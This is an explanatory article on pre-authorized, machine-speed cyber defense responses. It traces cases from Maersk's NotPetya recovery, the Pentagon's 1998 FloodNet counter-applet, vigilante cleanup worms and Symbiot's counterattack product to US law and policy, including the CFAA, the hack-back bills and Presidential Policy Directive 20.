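# Pre-authorized automated responses and machine-speed rules of engagement in cyber defense

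## What it means to authorize a cyber response in advance

Pre-authorization in cyber defense, also called standing authority, is permission that someone with authority gives in advance for a class of responses, so that no one has to approve each response during an attack. Software usually carries out the response, since the permission is meant to save the time a human decision would take. The software may be automated, meaning it makes a fixed response to a fixed trigger, or autonomous, meaning it chooses among responses itself. An everyday example of pre-authorization is an antivirus program that stops a malicious file without consulting the computer's owner. Pre-authorization is disputed when the response reaches someone else's computer. For these cases, governments have looked to the rules of engagement that already govern ships, aircraft and troops.

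### Seven minutes at Maersk

In June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya entered the network of the Danish shipping company A.P. Moller–Maersk through an automatic update to MeDoc, a program for submitting tax returns in Ukraine. The day before, an administrator with rights over the whole domain had logged on to the server that ran MeDoc, taken an inventory and logged off. NotPetya stole that administrator's credentials and used them to spread. Within seven minutes it had infected 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers and had more or less run out of things to infect, according to Adam Banks, Maersk's chief technology and information officer. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019) reports the conference talk in which he gave these timings.

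The people at Maersk were much slower. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account for *WIRED*, employees were running down hallways within half an hour, yelling to colleagues to switch off their machines, and technicians were unplugging computers in the middle of meetings. The IT staff took more than two hours to disconnect the global network.

Those two hours were spent on manual work, not on waiting for a manager's approval, but approval would also have come too late. If an alarm had sounded at the first infection, and the analyst on duty had needed ten minutes to find and brief someone authorized to take the network down, the answer would have come three minutes after the infection was complete.

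After NotPetya, Maersk reversed its procedure so that its systems disconnect a device when they detect something suspicious, and staff then discuss the reason with its owner. Banks credited this arrangement with containing Bad Rabbit, a related piece of malware that infected one employee's computer in Russia and spread no further, though he acknowledged that the two attacks were not identical. He also guessed that NotPetya would have hit only 400 to 500 machines if Maersk had given its administrators their powers for limited periods. That precaution might have prevented most of the damage that a faster response would have prevented.

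NotPetya spread by itself. Criminal intruders who move through a network by hand are slower, though they have been speeding up. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells defensive software and reports on the intrusions it observes, tracks "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. It reported an average of 29 minutes in 2025 and a fastest time of 27 seconds. A well-staffed security team has some chance to decide on a response in 29 minutes but none in 27 seconds, and it cannot know beforehand how fast an intruder will move.

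Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off of the access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The drop reflects a change in how criminals divide the work, with the first group now often installing the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure doesn't measure how soon damage follows.

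According to ExecutiveGov, Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber arm, said in August 2026 that AI agents can now do reconnaissance and write attack code in minutes or seconds instead of months or years. He said defenses must move as fast.

### Rules of engagement and unit self-defense

Armed forces faced the problem of delay long before they had networks to defend. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and how forces may act. The US military's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) lists three purposes for them: to pass guidance on the use of force from the President and the Secretary of Defense to deployed units, to control the transition from peacetime to combat, and to make planning easier. They matter most when a commander may be unable to reach higher authority.

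The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the general US text, the Standing Rules of Engagement, in June 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy. Its definitions of "hostile act" and "hostile intent" bear on cyber defense. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated, or force that directly impedes the mission of US forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against the same people and things. "Imminent" does not have to mean immediate, and a commander at any level may judge whether the use of force is imminent.

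Unit commanders faced with a hostile act or a show of hostile intent "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units, which is called unit self-defense. Requiring a ship's captain to ask Washington for permission to shoot down an incoming missile would abolish that right in practice, because the ship might be destroyed before the answer came. Governments can tolerate this much delegation because the permission is narrow. Commanders may use force only while the hostile act or show of hostile intent continues, and the nature, duration and scope of that force should not exceed what the defense requires. Broader purposes also require higher approval, and only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorize collective self-defense, which is the defense of foreign forces or foreign nationals.

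These definitions are American and do not apply everywhere. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base self-defense on domestic law and interpret it far more narrowly, which can limit how their soldiers may respond to ambiguous or indirect threats.

The Standing Rules also rely heavily on human judgment. Commanders are to weigh intelligence, political and military factors, and the technology involved, and the rules state that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. Before firing on an aircraft in self-defense, commanders should consider whether they have identified it correctly, whether it might be a civilian flight or a defector, and whether its crew might be lost or in distress. An automated defense works from the kind of list that the Standing Rules treat as insufficient. It can match the speed of unit self-defense, but whoever wrote the list had to weigh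 these factors before the attack happened.

When the Pentagon first tried to write standing rules for cyberspace, it was unsettled whether the right of self-defense applied to networks at all. General Keith Alexander, the first head of US Cyber Command, said it remained unclear whether a reasonable and proportional defense included shutting down a computer network, even one that a destructive attacker had taken over, according to the military news service DVIDS. In a 2009 study, the National Academies drew a more permissive implication from US doctrine, that a cyberweapon is like any other weapon and its use should require only the kinds of authority the rest of the military is already accustomed to. US orders and directives have since addressed who may approve which actions.

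### The four parts of a pre-authorization

A standing permission for a network must specify in writing much of what a ship's captain would judge on the spot. It has four parts: the trigger, the permitted actions, where they may take effect, and the duty to stop and report.

The trigger is the observable event that sets off the response. It can be specific, such as a file that matches the signature of known malware, or loose, such as Maersk's "something suspicious". The distinction between hostile act and hostile intent applies here too. Software that is already wiping disks resembles a hostile act. Probing the network for weak points might show hostile intent, but the source might also be a researcher or a customer's badly configured server. A looser trigger lets the defense act earlier but makes it wrong more often.

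Advance permission covers only certain responses, called the permitted actions. For example, permission to disconnect a laptop does not extend to deleting its files, even if deletion would also stop the attack.

The place of effect is the set of machines on which the response may have consequences. A response that takes effect only inside the defended network is an internal defensive measure, while one that takes effect on an outside system without the owner's permission is an external response action. The think tank interface links who should act to this boundary. Its *active cyber defense operations case studies cheat sheets* sort the places of effect by color, and on military maps blue conventionally marks one's own side and red the opponent's. Cybersecurity agencies and police may be suited to measures in the blue and green spaces, and intelligence agencies to those in the gray and red.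 A related interface policy brief puts a defined and limited scope first among the safeguards that every such measure should have.

The last part is the duty to stop and report. Under the Standing Rules, permission to use force ends when the hostile conduct ends, and commanders who defend US nationals or their property at sea must notify the Secretary of Defense as soon as practicable. Software needs both instructions spelled out, because a program with no stopping condition will keep acting after the attack has ended. Its action then becomes retaliation, which Dorothy Denning and Bradley Strawser class as offensive in *Active Cyber Defense* because it serves mainly to harm the source of a past attack rather than to stop a current one.

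### From blocking to acting on the attacker's machine

The responses that a pre-authorization might cover run roughly from the defender's own equipment outward.

The mildest response is blocking, in which the defender refuses traffic from a particular address or prevents a particular program from running. An intrusion prevention system does this when it detects hostile traffic and rewrites the firewall's rules to keep it out. Isolation cuts an entire device off from the network, as Maersk's systems do. Patching repairs the flaw the attacker is exploiting. All of these are internal defensive measures, but each can disrupt legitimate use. A blocked address may also carry legitimate traffic, an isolated device may be one that somebody needs, and a hasty patch can break the program.

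Defenders can use deception to keep an intruder busy. A honeypot, for example, is an isolated system that lures attackers in so that defenders can watch them. Redirecting traffic can involve outsiders. A defender can divert hostile packets to a log file on its own network or ask an upstream internet provider to drop them. It can also take over the domain names that the attacker's malware contacts for instructions, so that infected computers reach a harmless server instead.

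Outside the defender's own network, a response takes effect on a machine that somebody else owns. Denning and Strawser's example of action on third parties' machines is the Coreflood takedown of April 2011. Coreflood was a botnet, a network of more than two million hijacked computers under common control. Under a court order, a nonprofit replaced the botnet's command servers with its own, which then sent the malware on the infected computers a command to stop.

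Denning and Strawser use a case from Georgia as their example of action on the attacker's own machine. A hacker based in Russia had spent months stealing documents from Georgian ministries. Georgian officials let him infect one more computer, on which they had hidden a spying program in an archive titled "Georgian-NATO Agreement". When he downloaded and opened the archive, the program switched on his webcam and searched his files, where it found instructions from his handler. Denning and Strawser call this kind of operation a non-cooperative counterstrike. A looser term is hack back, which means breaking into or disrupting the system from which an attack seems to come, and usually refers to action by private victims.

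The word "seems" matters in that definition because the apparent source of an attack may not be the attacker. Denning and Strawser point out that most attacks arrive through machines that attackers have already compromised, so the immediate source may well be another victim. Attackers can also spoof, or fake, the origin of an attack. Attribution, the work of establishing which machine, person or state is responsible, generally takes longer than the attack. A defender with permission to act on an attacker's machine may therefore act on a bystander's and find out afterwards.

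### Denning's dimensions

Much of this activity is usually called active cyber defense, but Lachow's *Active Cyber Defense* found no commonly accepted definition of the term. Some writers use it as a euphemism for hacking back. A separate paper, *Active Cyber Defense: A Vision for Real Time Cyber Defense*, defines it by speed, as activity that stops or limits damage "in cyber-relevant time".

*Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense* (Denning, 2013) aims to distinguish the types of active defense and the legal and ethical issues that each raises. Denning, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, took her definition of active cyber defense from air defense. Her paper with Strawser defines it as direct defensive action to destroy, nullify or reduce the effectiveness of cyber threats, which is the Pentagon's definition of active air and missile defense with one term replaced.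 Passive defense is everything else that limits a threat's effectiveness, such as encryption, backups and staff training. Whether a measure is active or passive depends on what prompts it. A firewall rule that always closes an unused port is passive, but the same rule is part of an active defense if an intrusion prevention system writes it in response to an attack.

Denning and Strawser then describe any active defense along four dimensions. The scope of its effects is internal if they stay within the organization's own network and external if they reach beyond it. For degree of cooperation, a defense is cooperative if the owner of the affected network knows of the action and agrees to it. The types of effects are sharing (passing on information about a threat), collecting (gathering more of it), blocking (denying hostile activity) and pre-emptive (neutralizing the source). For degree of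 automation, a defense is automatic if it needs no human intervention and manual if its key steps require a person's approval. Under these definitions, the seven responses can be classified roughly as follows.

| Response | Scope of effects | Cooperation | Type of effects | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Internal; external if a provider drops the traffic | Cooperative | Blocking | Usually automatic |
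| Isolate | Internal | Cooperative | Blocking | Automatic at Maersk |
| Patch | Internal | Cooperative | Closest to blocking | Either |
| Deceive | Internal, unless the bait carries code out | Cooperative on the same condition | Collecting | People set the trap; monitoring can be automatic |
| Redirect traffic | Internal or external | Depends on whose traffic or domain names | Blocking, collecting | Automatic after manual preparation |
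| Act on a third party's machine | External | Non-cooperative without the owner's consent | Pre-emptive | Mixed in the Coreflood case |
| Act on the attacker's machine | External | Non-cooperative | Collecting or pre-emptive | Mixed in the Georgian case |

Patching doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between active and passive defense. Denning and Strawser classify repairing vulnerabilities as passive. By their reasoning about the firewall rule, it becomes active only when a defender patches in response to a particular attack.

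The last column matters most for pre-authorization, and the other columns don't determine it. Any of the seven responses could run without a person. In the Coreflood case, the stop commands went out automatically, but only after people had analyzed the malware, considered what the command would do and obtained the court order. The Georgian spyware also worked by itself once the hacker had opened the file, but a long manual investigation came first. In both operations, execution was automatic, but people had made a decision about one known target. Pre-authorizing a response to a class of future attacks removes that decision, since nobody can examine a target that has not yet appeared.

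### The argument from speed and the main objection

Jan Kallberg, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, made a concise case for pre-authorization in a 2020 opinion piece for C4ISRNET. In the early Cold War, he wrote, planners who were used to having days to react turned to pre-authorization because intercontinental missiles left them only minutes. He argued that cyber defenders had the same problem, and that the decision cycle many of them had borrowed from the military (observe, orient, decide, act) would soon take too long to be useful. Since leaders might have no time to make decisions during an attack, organizations should work out the likely scenarios and approve responses in advance. He expected AI to take over the tactical moves while people kept the operational decisions.

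Denning and Strawser add a moral argument. If an attacker is trying to make a power generator explode, they write, an automatic response that blocks the attack without causing unnecessary harm is better than a manual response that comes too late. Always waiting for a person to respond can therefore also harm people.

Kallberg acknowledges two weaknesses. Defenders base their scenarios on their own understanding of their systems, including parts they wrongly believe are secure. Attackers can also probe a network continuously, possibly with machine learning, until they know what triggers the automatic response and how to avoid it. The second weakness is probably worse than he acknowledges, because an attacker who knows the trigger can also set it off deliberately to take machines offline or, by spoofing the source, to aim the response at someone else.

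He also says little about where the response takes effect, and most of the dispute depends on that. His argument is persuasive when a company isolates its own laptop, because the company suffers the consequences of an error and can reconnect the laptop. The argument does not apply unchanged to a stranger's server, whose owner never agreed to the risk.

The main objection to pre-authorization is that a mistaken response also happens at machine speed. If Maersk's rule had wrongly classified a routine software update as the start of an infection, it could have disconnected thousands of healthy computers in a few minutes, before an analyst could notice the pattern. Denning and Strawser contrast automatic missile defense with Operation Noble Eagle, the US air patrols that began on September 11, 2001, in which people decide what to do about suspicious aircraft. Most incidents there turn out not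 to be hostile, and by the time Denning and Strawser wrote, the pilots had not shot down any aircraft. A fixed rule accounts only for what its author foresaw, while a person can consider the likely source of a threat, its nature and the consequences of acting in each case.

How much harm a mistaken response could do depends on the machine it affects. Denning and Strawser argue that in many cases nobody is harmed, because the defense only deletes packets or diverts them to a log. If an innocent person's computer does go down, the harm is usually temporary, limited to property and possible to compensate. But computers also run hospital life support and power grids, where an over-broad block or shutdown might kill people. Denning and Strawser base this objection on possible cases rather than recorded accidents, so it concerns how severe errors could be and leaves open how often they happen.

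They are generally sympathetic to active defense, but they conclude that defenders should not automate a defense if doing so creates too great a risk of impermissible harm, even if the defense is useless without automation. They are optimistic that most forms of active defense have predictable effects and that defenders may automate them in many cases. Coreflood gives some reason for caution about that optimism. The government had analyzed the malware and held a court order, but it sent only the stop command, in part because it feared that deleting the code might damage the infected computers in unanticipated ways.

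## The first automated counterattacks, 1998 to 2004

### The Pentagon's reply to FloodNet

On September 9, 1998 (September 7 in one report), a group of artists and activists called the Electronic Disturbance Theater staged what it called a virtual sit-in against the Pentagon. The group supported the Zapatista rebels in Chiapas, Mexico, and objected to US backing for the Mexican government. Anyone who opened its website received FloodNet, a small Java program, or applet, that kept sending requests to the Pentagon's public site, DefenseLink, as long as the browser stayed open. With enough visitors, the requests might have overwhelmed the server.

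The group had announced the protest, so the Pentagon had time to prepare. According to Government Executive's *DoD launches Internet counterattack* (1998), its specialists wrote a program that recognized the protesters' FloodNet requests and sent back a second program, which shut down the browser on the protester's own computer. This was an early case of pre-authorization, because people had chosen the response beforehand and the software applied it to anyone who sent a FloodNet request.

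Pentagon spokeswoman Susan Hansen confirmed that the Pentagon knew of the threat and took action, but she would not specify the measures. She said browsers got a message that the group's server was unavailable. However, Route Fifty's *DOD bites back at hackers preying on its Web servers* (1998) cites an unnamed defense official who confirmed the group's claim that the Pentagon had aimed a hostile applet at the protesters.

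Ricardo Dominguez, a member of the group, said that the applet ran a row of coffee cups across the bottom of the screen and crashed the browser (Schwartau, 1999, *Cyber-civil disobedience*). Schwartau's unnamed Pentagon sources said that the Defense Information Systems Agency had orchestrated the response. None of the three articles names the official who approved it.

Schwartau called it the first known case of the US military launching a cyber counter-offensive against people inside the United States. The incident raised the question of whether the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law against using the military for domestic law enforcement, applied to networks. The protesters considered suing and, on January 1, 1999, released FloodNet to the public.

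The response may also have been unnecessary. The Frankfurt Stock Exchange, which the group also targeted, reported little or no impact, and none of the articles mentions a counterattack from Frankfurt. So although defense officials reported that FloodNet had little impact, the applet may not have been the reason.

### A framework for military rules

The applet is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon policy described in *Internet Attacks*, a paper that William Yurcik and David Doss of Illinois State University completed after September 11, 2001. The paper called the policy "purely passive". Under it, the military could track an attack, but had to hand the case to law enforcement if it identified an attacker who was not acting for a state. A 1999 National Research Council report had warned that this restraint could seriously damage US military capabilities, and urged the Pentagon to seek new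 rules of engagement.

Yurcik and Doss found no rules specific to what people then called information warfare, so they started from the Standing Rules of Engagement and their definitions of hostile act and hostile intent. Intent was harder to apply, because what looks like an attack on a network may be exploration before an attack, espionage or vandalism. They suggested that a state should not have a right to respond to every peacetime penetration of a government computer, but should presumptively have one when the intruder enters a sensitive system critical to vital national interests. This presumption would suit an automatic defense better than a test of intent, because defenders can list their critical systems in advance, though it would not distinguish espionage from sabotage.

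They saw five practical problems with letting the military hack back:

- The counterattack might have unexpected technical consequences.
- The law restricts military action on US soil.
- The military would need clearance from the countries whose routers carry the traffic.
- The attacker is hard to identify.
- There were too few staff to do the work.

Automation would relieve the staff shortage, but it would leave less time to identify the attacker or foresee side effects. It also cannot obtain another country's consent during an attack, so someone would have to get that consent beforehand.

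Their recommendations were mostly diplomatic. They wanted international definitions of "force" and "armed attack" and joint investigation and prosecution of attackers. They also wanted the US to weigh its offensive opportunities against its vulnerabilities. The fourth recommendation, that the government prepare its plans ahead of time instead of making policy during an attack, comes closest to pre-authorization. Their account of the 1999 Kosovo war shows why. According to the official explanation, by the time Pentagon lawyers had approved a network attack on Serbia, it was no longer needed. That was an offensive operation, but a defense that waits for legal review faces the same delay.

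Apart from the suggestion about critical systems, Yurcik and Doss did not specify triggers, permitted actions, or who should approve a response, so nobody could have programmed a defense from their framework.

### Worms against worms

Private programmers had already written automatic responses. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red*. Some computers were still infected in September, when two programmers published worms designed to clean them up.

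Markus Kern's worm, CRclean, responded only to attacks. When a machine infected with Code Red tried to infect a computer running CRclean, CRclean broke into that machine, removed Code Red and installed itself there. Code Green, written by a programmer using the name Herbert HexXer, searched for infected machines, including ones that had never attacked the computer it was running on.

An infection attempt is good evidence that the machine making it is infected, so CRclean, which responded only to such attempts, had less of an attribution problem than most counterattacks. Its traffic would also have declined as the infection did, while Code Green's searching would have put an extra load on networks that Code Red was already straining. Responding only to attacks made CRclean look more like self-defense, but both worms were designed to enter and change other people's computers without the owners'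 consent.

HexXer and Kern were both cautious about their worms. According to LinuxSecurity's *automatic patching will it make the world safe from worms*, HexXer left users to assemble the code and disclaimed responsibility for any damage, and Kern deliberately broke his before posting it. Both wanted to push owners into patching. Weaver and Ellis, two researchers who studied such "white worms", class Code Green as written but not released. So neither design seems to have had a real test.

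In August 2003 a worm called Blaster, or MSBlaster, spread through a flaw in Windows. CBS News' *Vigilante Justice In Cyberspace* reports that another worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi, appeared a week later, entered computers through the same flaw and tried to install the patch that closed it. Welchia also removed Blaster. Its design was closer to Code Green's than to CRclean's, because it searched for vulnerable machines without waiting for an attack.

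The worm's searching clogged networks despite its author's good intentions, because a worm generates the same traffic whether it repairs computers or wrecks them. Denning told CBS News that earlier worms had delayed flights and shut down cash machines and 911 systems, and that releasing any kind of worm would be dangerous.

eWeek's *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea* adds an objection that would hold even if Welchia had caused no congestion: nobody had given its author the right to decide what code other people should run. The owner of a machine that Welchia patched had no chance to test the patch first. The court that approved the Coreflood takedown eight years later could at least examine what the government proposed to do. Nobody did that for Welchia.

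### Symbiot's rules of engagement

In March 2004 Symbiot, a company in Austin, Texas, tried to turn counterattack into a commercial product. Its system, iSIMS, combined hardware, software and support services. The company's president, Mike Erwin, and chief scientist, Paco Nathan, set out accompanying "rules of engagement for information warfare". They appealed to the military principles of necessity and proportionality, under which a response should match the ferocity of the attack.

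According to Datamation, the software would first assess the risk, gather information about the attacker and confirm the attacker's identity. If the attack was intense, lengthy and damaging enough, the customer's IT or security manager could choose from a graduated set of responses:

1. Block the traffic or divert it.
2. Send the contents of the attacking packets back to their source.
3. Gain access to the attacker's system, then disable, destroy or take control of what is on it.
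4. Send exploits tailored to the weaknesses of the attacker's machine.
5. Strike preemptively at a source known to be orchestrating attacks.

Symbiot's position paper also allowed for flooding the attacking computers with data. Gaudin (2004), in *Plan to Fight Back Against Hackers Causes Stir*, reports that Erwin sorted the responses by damage into non-destructive, destructive but recoverable, and destructive and non-recoverable. Erwin added that blocking, shunning and diverting would deal with most threats.

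The preemptive strike contradicted the principles Symbiot cited. The company wrote that such retaliation "could be far in excess of the attack" under way. Under the Standing Rules, a commander may not exceed what the defense requires, and Yurcik and Doss note that customary international law forbids using force to retaliate or punish.

Symbiot also had no authority to delegate, unlike the President or the Secretary of Defense. The company told CBS News that any decision to act was the client's, and it did not indemnify clients against legal liability. Its website advised customers to find out for themselves what the law allowed.

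Most critics focused on hijacked machines. Graham Titterington, an analyst at Ovum, said that because of them a counterattack would probably miss its real target. Richard Starnes of Cable and Wireless worried that a flood of traffic could knock internet providers, businesses and home users offline on its way to the target. Both remarks come from a ZDNet UK article that a member of the North American Network Operators Group excerpted on the group's mailing list (NANOG, 2004).

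Erwin replied that an infected machine no longer under its owner's control "is no longer an innocent bystander". This is a reasonable argument for blocking the machine's traffic, since the attack is real whether or not the owner knows about it, but a poor one for disabling the machine. George Bakos of Dartmouth's Institute for Security Technology Studies told Datamation that defenders can't know what a machine is worth to its owner, and that it might belong to an emergency service, a hospital or a utility.

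Tracing the attacker past the hijacked machines would not necessarily solve this. Adrian Vanzyl, chief executive of the security firm Seclarity, described a victim tracing an attack back by exploiting the same weaknesses as the attacker, breaking into every machine along the route.

Another post to NANOG warned that if enough sites ran the product and one appeared to attack another, their counterattacks could set each other off in a loop and bring down major network providers. This would require the counterattacks to launch automatically. In Datamation's description, a manager chooses them, which would slow or stop a loop but also give up some of automation's speed advantage.

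Symbiot launched iSIMS in April and claimed that it was in use on several corporate, government and military networks. The company would not name the clients or say whether any had used the aggressive responses, so there is no public evidence that anyone ever used the product to strike back.

William Hurley, a Symbiot executive, defended the idea a year later. His blog post, whurleyvision's *Self Defending Networks, Aggressive Network Self-Defense, and Vigilantes on the net* (2005), cites a precedent from December 1999, when the company Conxion struck back at a denial-of-service attack on the World Trade Organization. He still wanted striking back to be an option, but he thought buyers might come to expect all security software to include the responses that stopped short of it.

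### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Titterington also said that a counterattack would be illegal wherever hacking was. In the United States, the law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Among other things, it makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing someone else's computer without authorization, or to damage the computer intentionally by sending it code. An attacker who uses a computer in an attack does not thereby authorize the victim to enter it. If the attacker hijacked the computer, its owner hasn't authorized the victim either.

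The act exempts authorized investigative, protective and intelligence activity by government agencies, but it has no exemption for victims. A company that breaks into the server attacking it risks prosecution under the same law as its attacker. Blocking traffic at its own firewall does not carry this risk, because the company is not entering anyone else's machine. Some lawyers looked to older doctrines for a way around this prohibition. The 2003 Black Hat talk *Strike and Counterstrike* explored whether victims of worms and viruses could invoke self-defense or self-help, neither of which the act mentions.

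### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, tried to change the act by introducing the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017) in the House in October 2017. He reintroduced it in June 2019 with nearly the same text. According to the bill's findings, law enforcement could not keep up with computer crime, and the Justice Department had prosecuted only 153 cases of computer fraud in 2015.

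The bills would have made two main changes. The first would have exempted beacons from the act. Beacons are programs that a defender plants among its own files and that report their location after a thief copies them. The exemption would have applied only if the beacon did not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the attacker's computer or intentionally open a back door into it.

The second would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defense to criminal prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to gather information for identifying the attacker, disrupting the intrusion or monitoring the attacker's behavior. The defense would not have covered victims who intentionally destroyed other people's data, intentionally gained intrusive access to an intermediary's computer or created a threat to public health or safety. The exclusion for destroying data applied only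 to other people's data, so the bills seemed to let victims delete their own stolen files. Berengaut and Austin (2018), in *Litigation Options For Post-Cyberattack 'Active Defense'*, read the proposal as allowing victims to retrieve and destroy such files.

The bills offered limited protection. Prosecutors could still have brought charges, leaving the victim to raise the defense in court. Anyone in the United States whom a victim targeted could still have sued. The bills could not change foreign law, so they included a warning to take extreme care when an attacker's computer might be abroad. The defense would also have expired after two years.

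Before entering an attacker's computer, a victim would have had to notify the FBI and wait for it to acknowledge receipt. The notice had to identify the intended target and explain how the victim would avoid damaging intermediary computers. The victim would not have needed the FBI's approval, but having to identify the target and wait for a reply would have ruled out a machine-speed response. Beacons, which needed no notice, were the only response that the bills would have let a company set up in advance and leave to run by itself.

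The bills would have legalized some reconnaissance and disruption, but not CRclean or most of Symbiot's stronger responses. CRclean was built to enter hijacked computers, which the bills treated as intermediaries, and flooding a machine with data does not gather information from it.

Congress passed neither bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019) noted that the second bill had more cosponsors than the first, but that none of its supporters sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which had to consider it. The second bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019). A presidential memorandum of August 2026 raised the role of private firms again.

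## US rules on who may approve a defensive cyber operation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts authorized government activity, so a federal agency may be able to do lawfully what a private victim can't. Someone in the government still has to approve the operation. Since 2005, US rules have given that decision variously to military commanders, the Secretary of Defense, the President and, most recently, two officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments.

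A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. Malware on a US military network and in several American hospitals receives commands from a server that an unknown customer rents from a hosting company in a neutral country. Other customers use the same server. A defender could block traffic between its own network and the server, send the server ordinary internet traffic meant to cut its connections to the malware, or break into the server and disable it.

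The government has published only some of the rules that would apply. The Pentagon released the 2005 rules with heavy redactions, and a 2012 presidential directive became public through a leak. A 2018 memorandum is still classified, so outsiders depend on officials' remarks and press reports for its contents. The White House published its 2026 memorandum except for an annex.

### The Standing Rules and a redacted page

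The Standing Rules of Engagement are "permissive in nature", which means a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or reserves it for someone more senior. The reservations for networks are in an enclosure on information operations, a category that then included electronic warfare, computer network operations and deception. Three are legible in the copy the Department of Defense released. The Secretary of Defense must authorize offensive information operations that would affect foreign safety or navigation devices in peacetime, tactical deception that involves intruding on information systems, and the use of email or web pages for psychological operations.

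Most of the page on responses to a hostile act is redacted. One legible line covers actions to identify the source, and another covers actions to "affect adversely intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally using generally accepted protocols". Protocols are shared rules for exchanging data between computers, so the phrase suggests traffic that any machine might send rather than a break-in. The redactions hide who could approve these actions, including whether a commander could take them alone.

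The rented server could be an "intermediary" system, meaning one between the attacker and the victim. The drafters had therefore considered defenses that would disturb a bystander's machine, as long as the effect was small and brief. They were more protective of bystanders in space, where forces should, as far as practicable, avoid defensive actions that could cause harmful interference with the assets of non-hostile parties.

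The Standing Rules also contain a form of pre-authorization. Once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, US troops may engage it without waiting for a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. This rule would be hard to apply to the rented server, because the authority would first have to know whose force was using it.

General Alexander of Cyber Command told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Joint Staff was reviewing the 2005 rules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber Rules of Engagement*, he expected the new rules to identify the authorities needed "to maximize pre-authorization of defense responses and empower activity at the lowest level". He thought US forces could stop some attacks in progress with minimal risk. But going after "a computer in foreign space" would probably require approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense, which he considered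 sensible. On that view, a local defender could block traffic from a rented foreign server but would probably need their approval to act against the server itself.

Alexander expected the revised rules within months. The copy the Pentagon released in 2023 is still the 2005 text, so it doesn't show how much pre-authorization he got.

### Presidential Policy Directive 20

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in mid-October 2012, and the *Washington Post* reported on it a month later, citing unnamed sources. According to FCW's *New rules for cyber warfare put the military on the offense* (2012), the *Post* reported that the directive let the military go on the offensive to foil attacks on government and private networks. Dark Reading's *Obama Secret Order Authorizes Cybersecurity Strikebacks* quotes a senior official who told the *Post* that network defense is "what you're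 doing inside your own networks", while cyber operations happen outside them and may have defensive purposes.

The US government released little information about Presidential Policy Directive 20. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) mentioned "principles and processes" and said the policy was classified. The National Security Agency refused to release the directive to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), according to EPIC (2013). The text leaked in June 2013.

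The leaked text, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, is more restrained than the early coverage suggested. Apart from one emergency power for the Secretary of Defense, it granted no agency new authority. It mainly set conditions for operations outside the government's own networks, and four of its definitions matter here:

- **Network defense** protects a computer or network, and its owner either carries it out or consents to it. It never involves unauthorized access to anyone's system.
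- **Defensive cyber effects operations** produce effects outside US government networks in order to defend against imminent threats, ongoing attacks or other malicious activity. The effects can range from manipulating data to destroying a system.
- **Nonintrusive defensive countermeasures** are defensive cyber effects operations that need no unauthorized access and create only the minimum effects needed to mitigate the threat.
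- **Offensive cyber effects operations** are the remaining operations meant to produce effects outside US government networks, not counting intelligence collection.

The directive used "countermeasures" differently from international law, where a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop acting unlawfully.

Under these definitions, an operation's purpose determines whether it is defensive or offensive. Disabling the rented server to cut off the malware would be defensive, but disabling it later to punish the renter would be offensive, even if the code and the damage were identical.

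Blocking the server would be network defense, which the directive left to existing arrangements. Sending it ordinary traffic to break its connections might be a nonintrusive countermeasure. This resembles the "generally accepted protocols" response of 2005, but the directive gave no examples. In late 2012 the government was still working out how to use such countermeasures, its mildest external response. The directive ordered the Secretary of Defense to develop a plan for testing, reviewing and implementing them, with the first phase due in two months, but did not give them a quicker route to approval.

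Breaking into the server could require the President's approval. The President had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which meant loss of life, significant damage to property, significant responses against the United States, serious harm to US foreign policy or serious economic harm to the country. The head of the agency conducting the operation judged whether such consequences were likely, so an official who wanted to act quickly would also be deciding whether to ask the President. For a server in a neutral country, that judgment would depend largely on how the official expected that country's government to react.

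The neutral government had a say too. The United States had to obtain consent from any country where it expected effects, with three exceptions:

- The President had approved, and the Secretary of Defense had ordered, a military action that authorized operations without consent.
- The operation was an exercise of self-defense under international law, and the government gave notice afterwards.
- The President decided that an exception was necessary, after applying a high threshold of need and effectiveness relative to the risks.

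If none of these applied, disabling the server would have to wait for a foreign government. That rules out a machine-speed response unless that government consented in advance.

Agencies also had to make "all reasonable efforts, under circumstances prevailing at the time" to identify the adversary, the owner and location of the target, and the people the operation could affect. The qualification about circumstances allows a defender to check less when an attack is fast, but the other customers on the server then get less protection.

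### Emergency action without the President

The directive authorized the Secretary of Defense to take an "emergency cyber action" if there was no time to obtain whatever presidential approval would otherwise be necessary. Other agency heads with suitable authority could do the same under procedures that the President had approved. The official first had to determine that:

- the action was necessary in self-defense to prevent imminent loss of life, or significant damage with enduring national impact on essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions
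- network defense or law enforcement would be insufficient or too late, and no previously approved activity would be more appropriate
- significant consequences were unlikely
- the action would be nonlethal in purpose and effect
- its magnitude, scope and duration would not exceed what the threat required
- other agencies had coordinated on it, when practicable
- it was consistent with US law and policy.

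The official then had to report to the President as soon as feasible.

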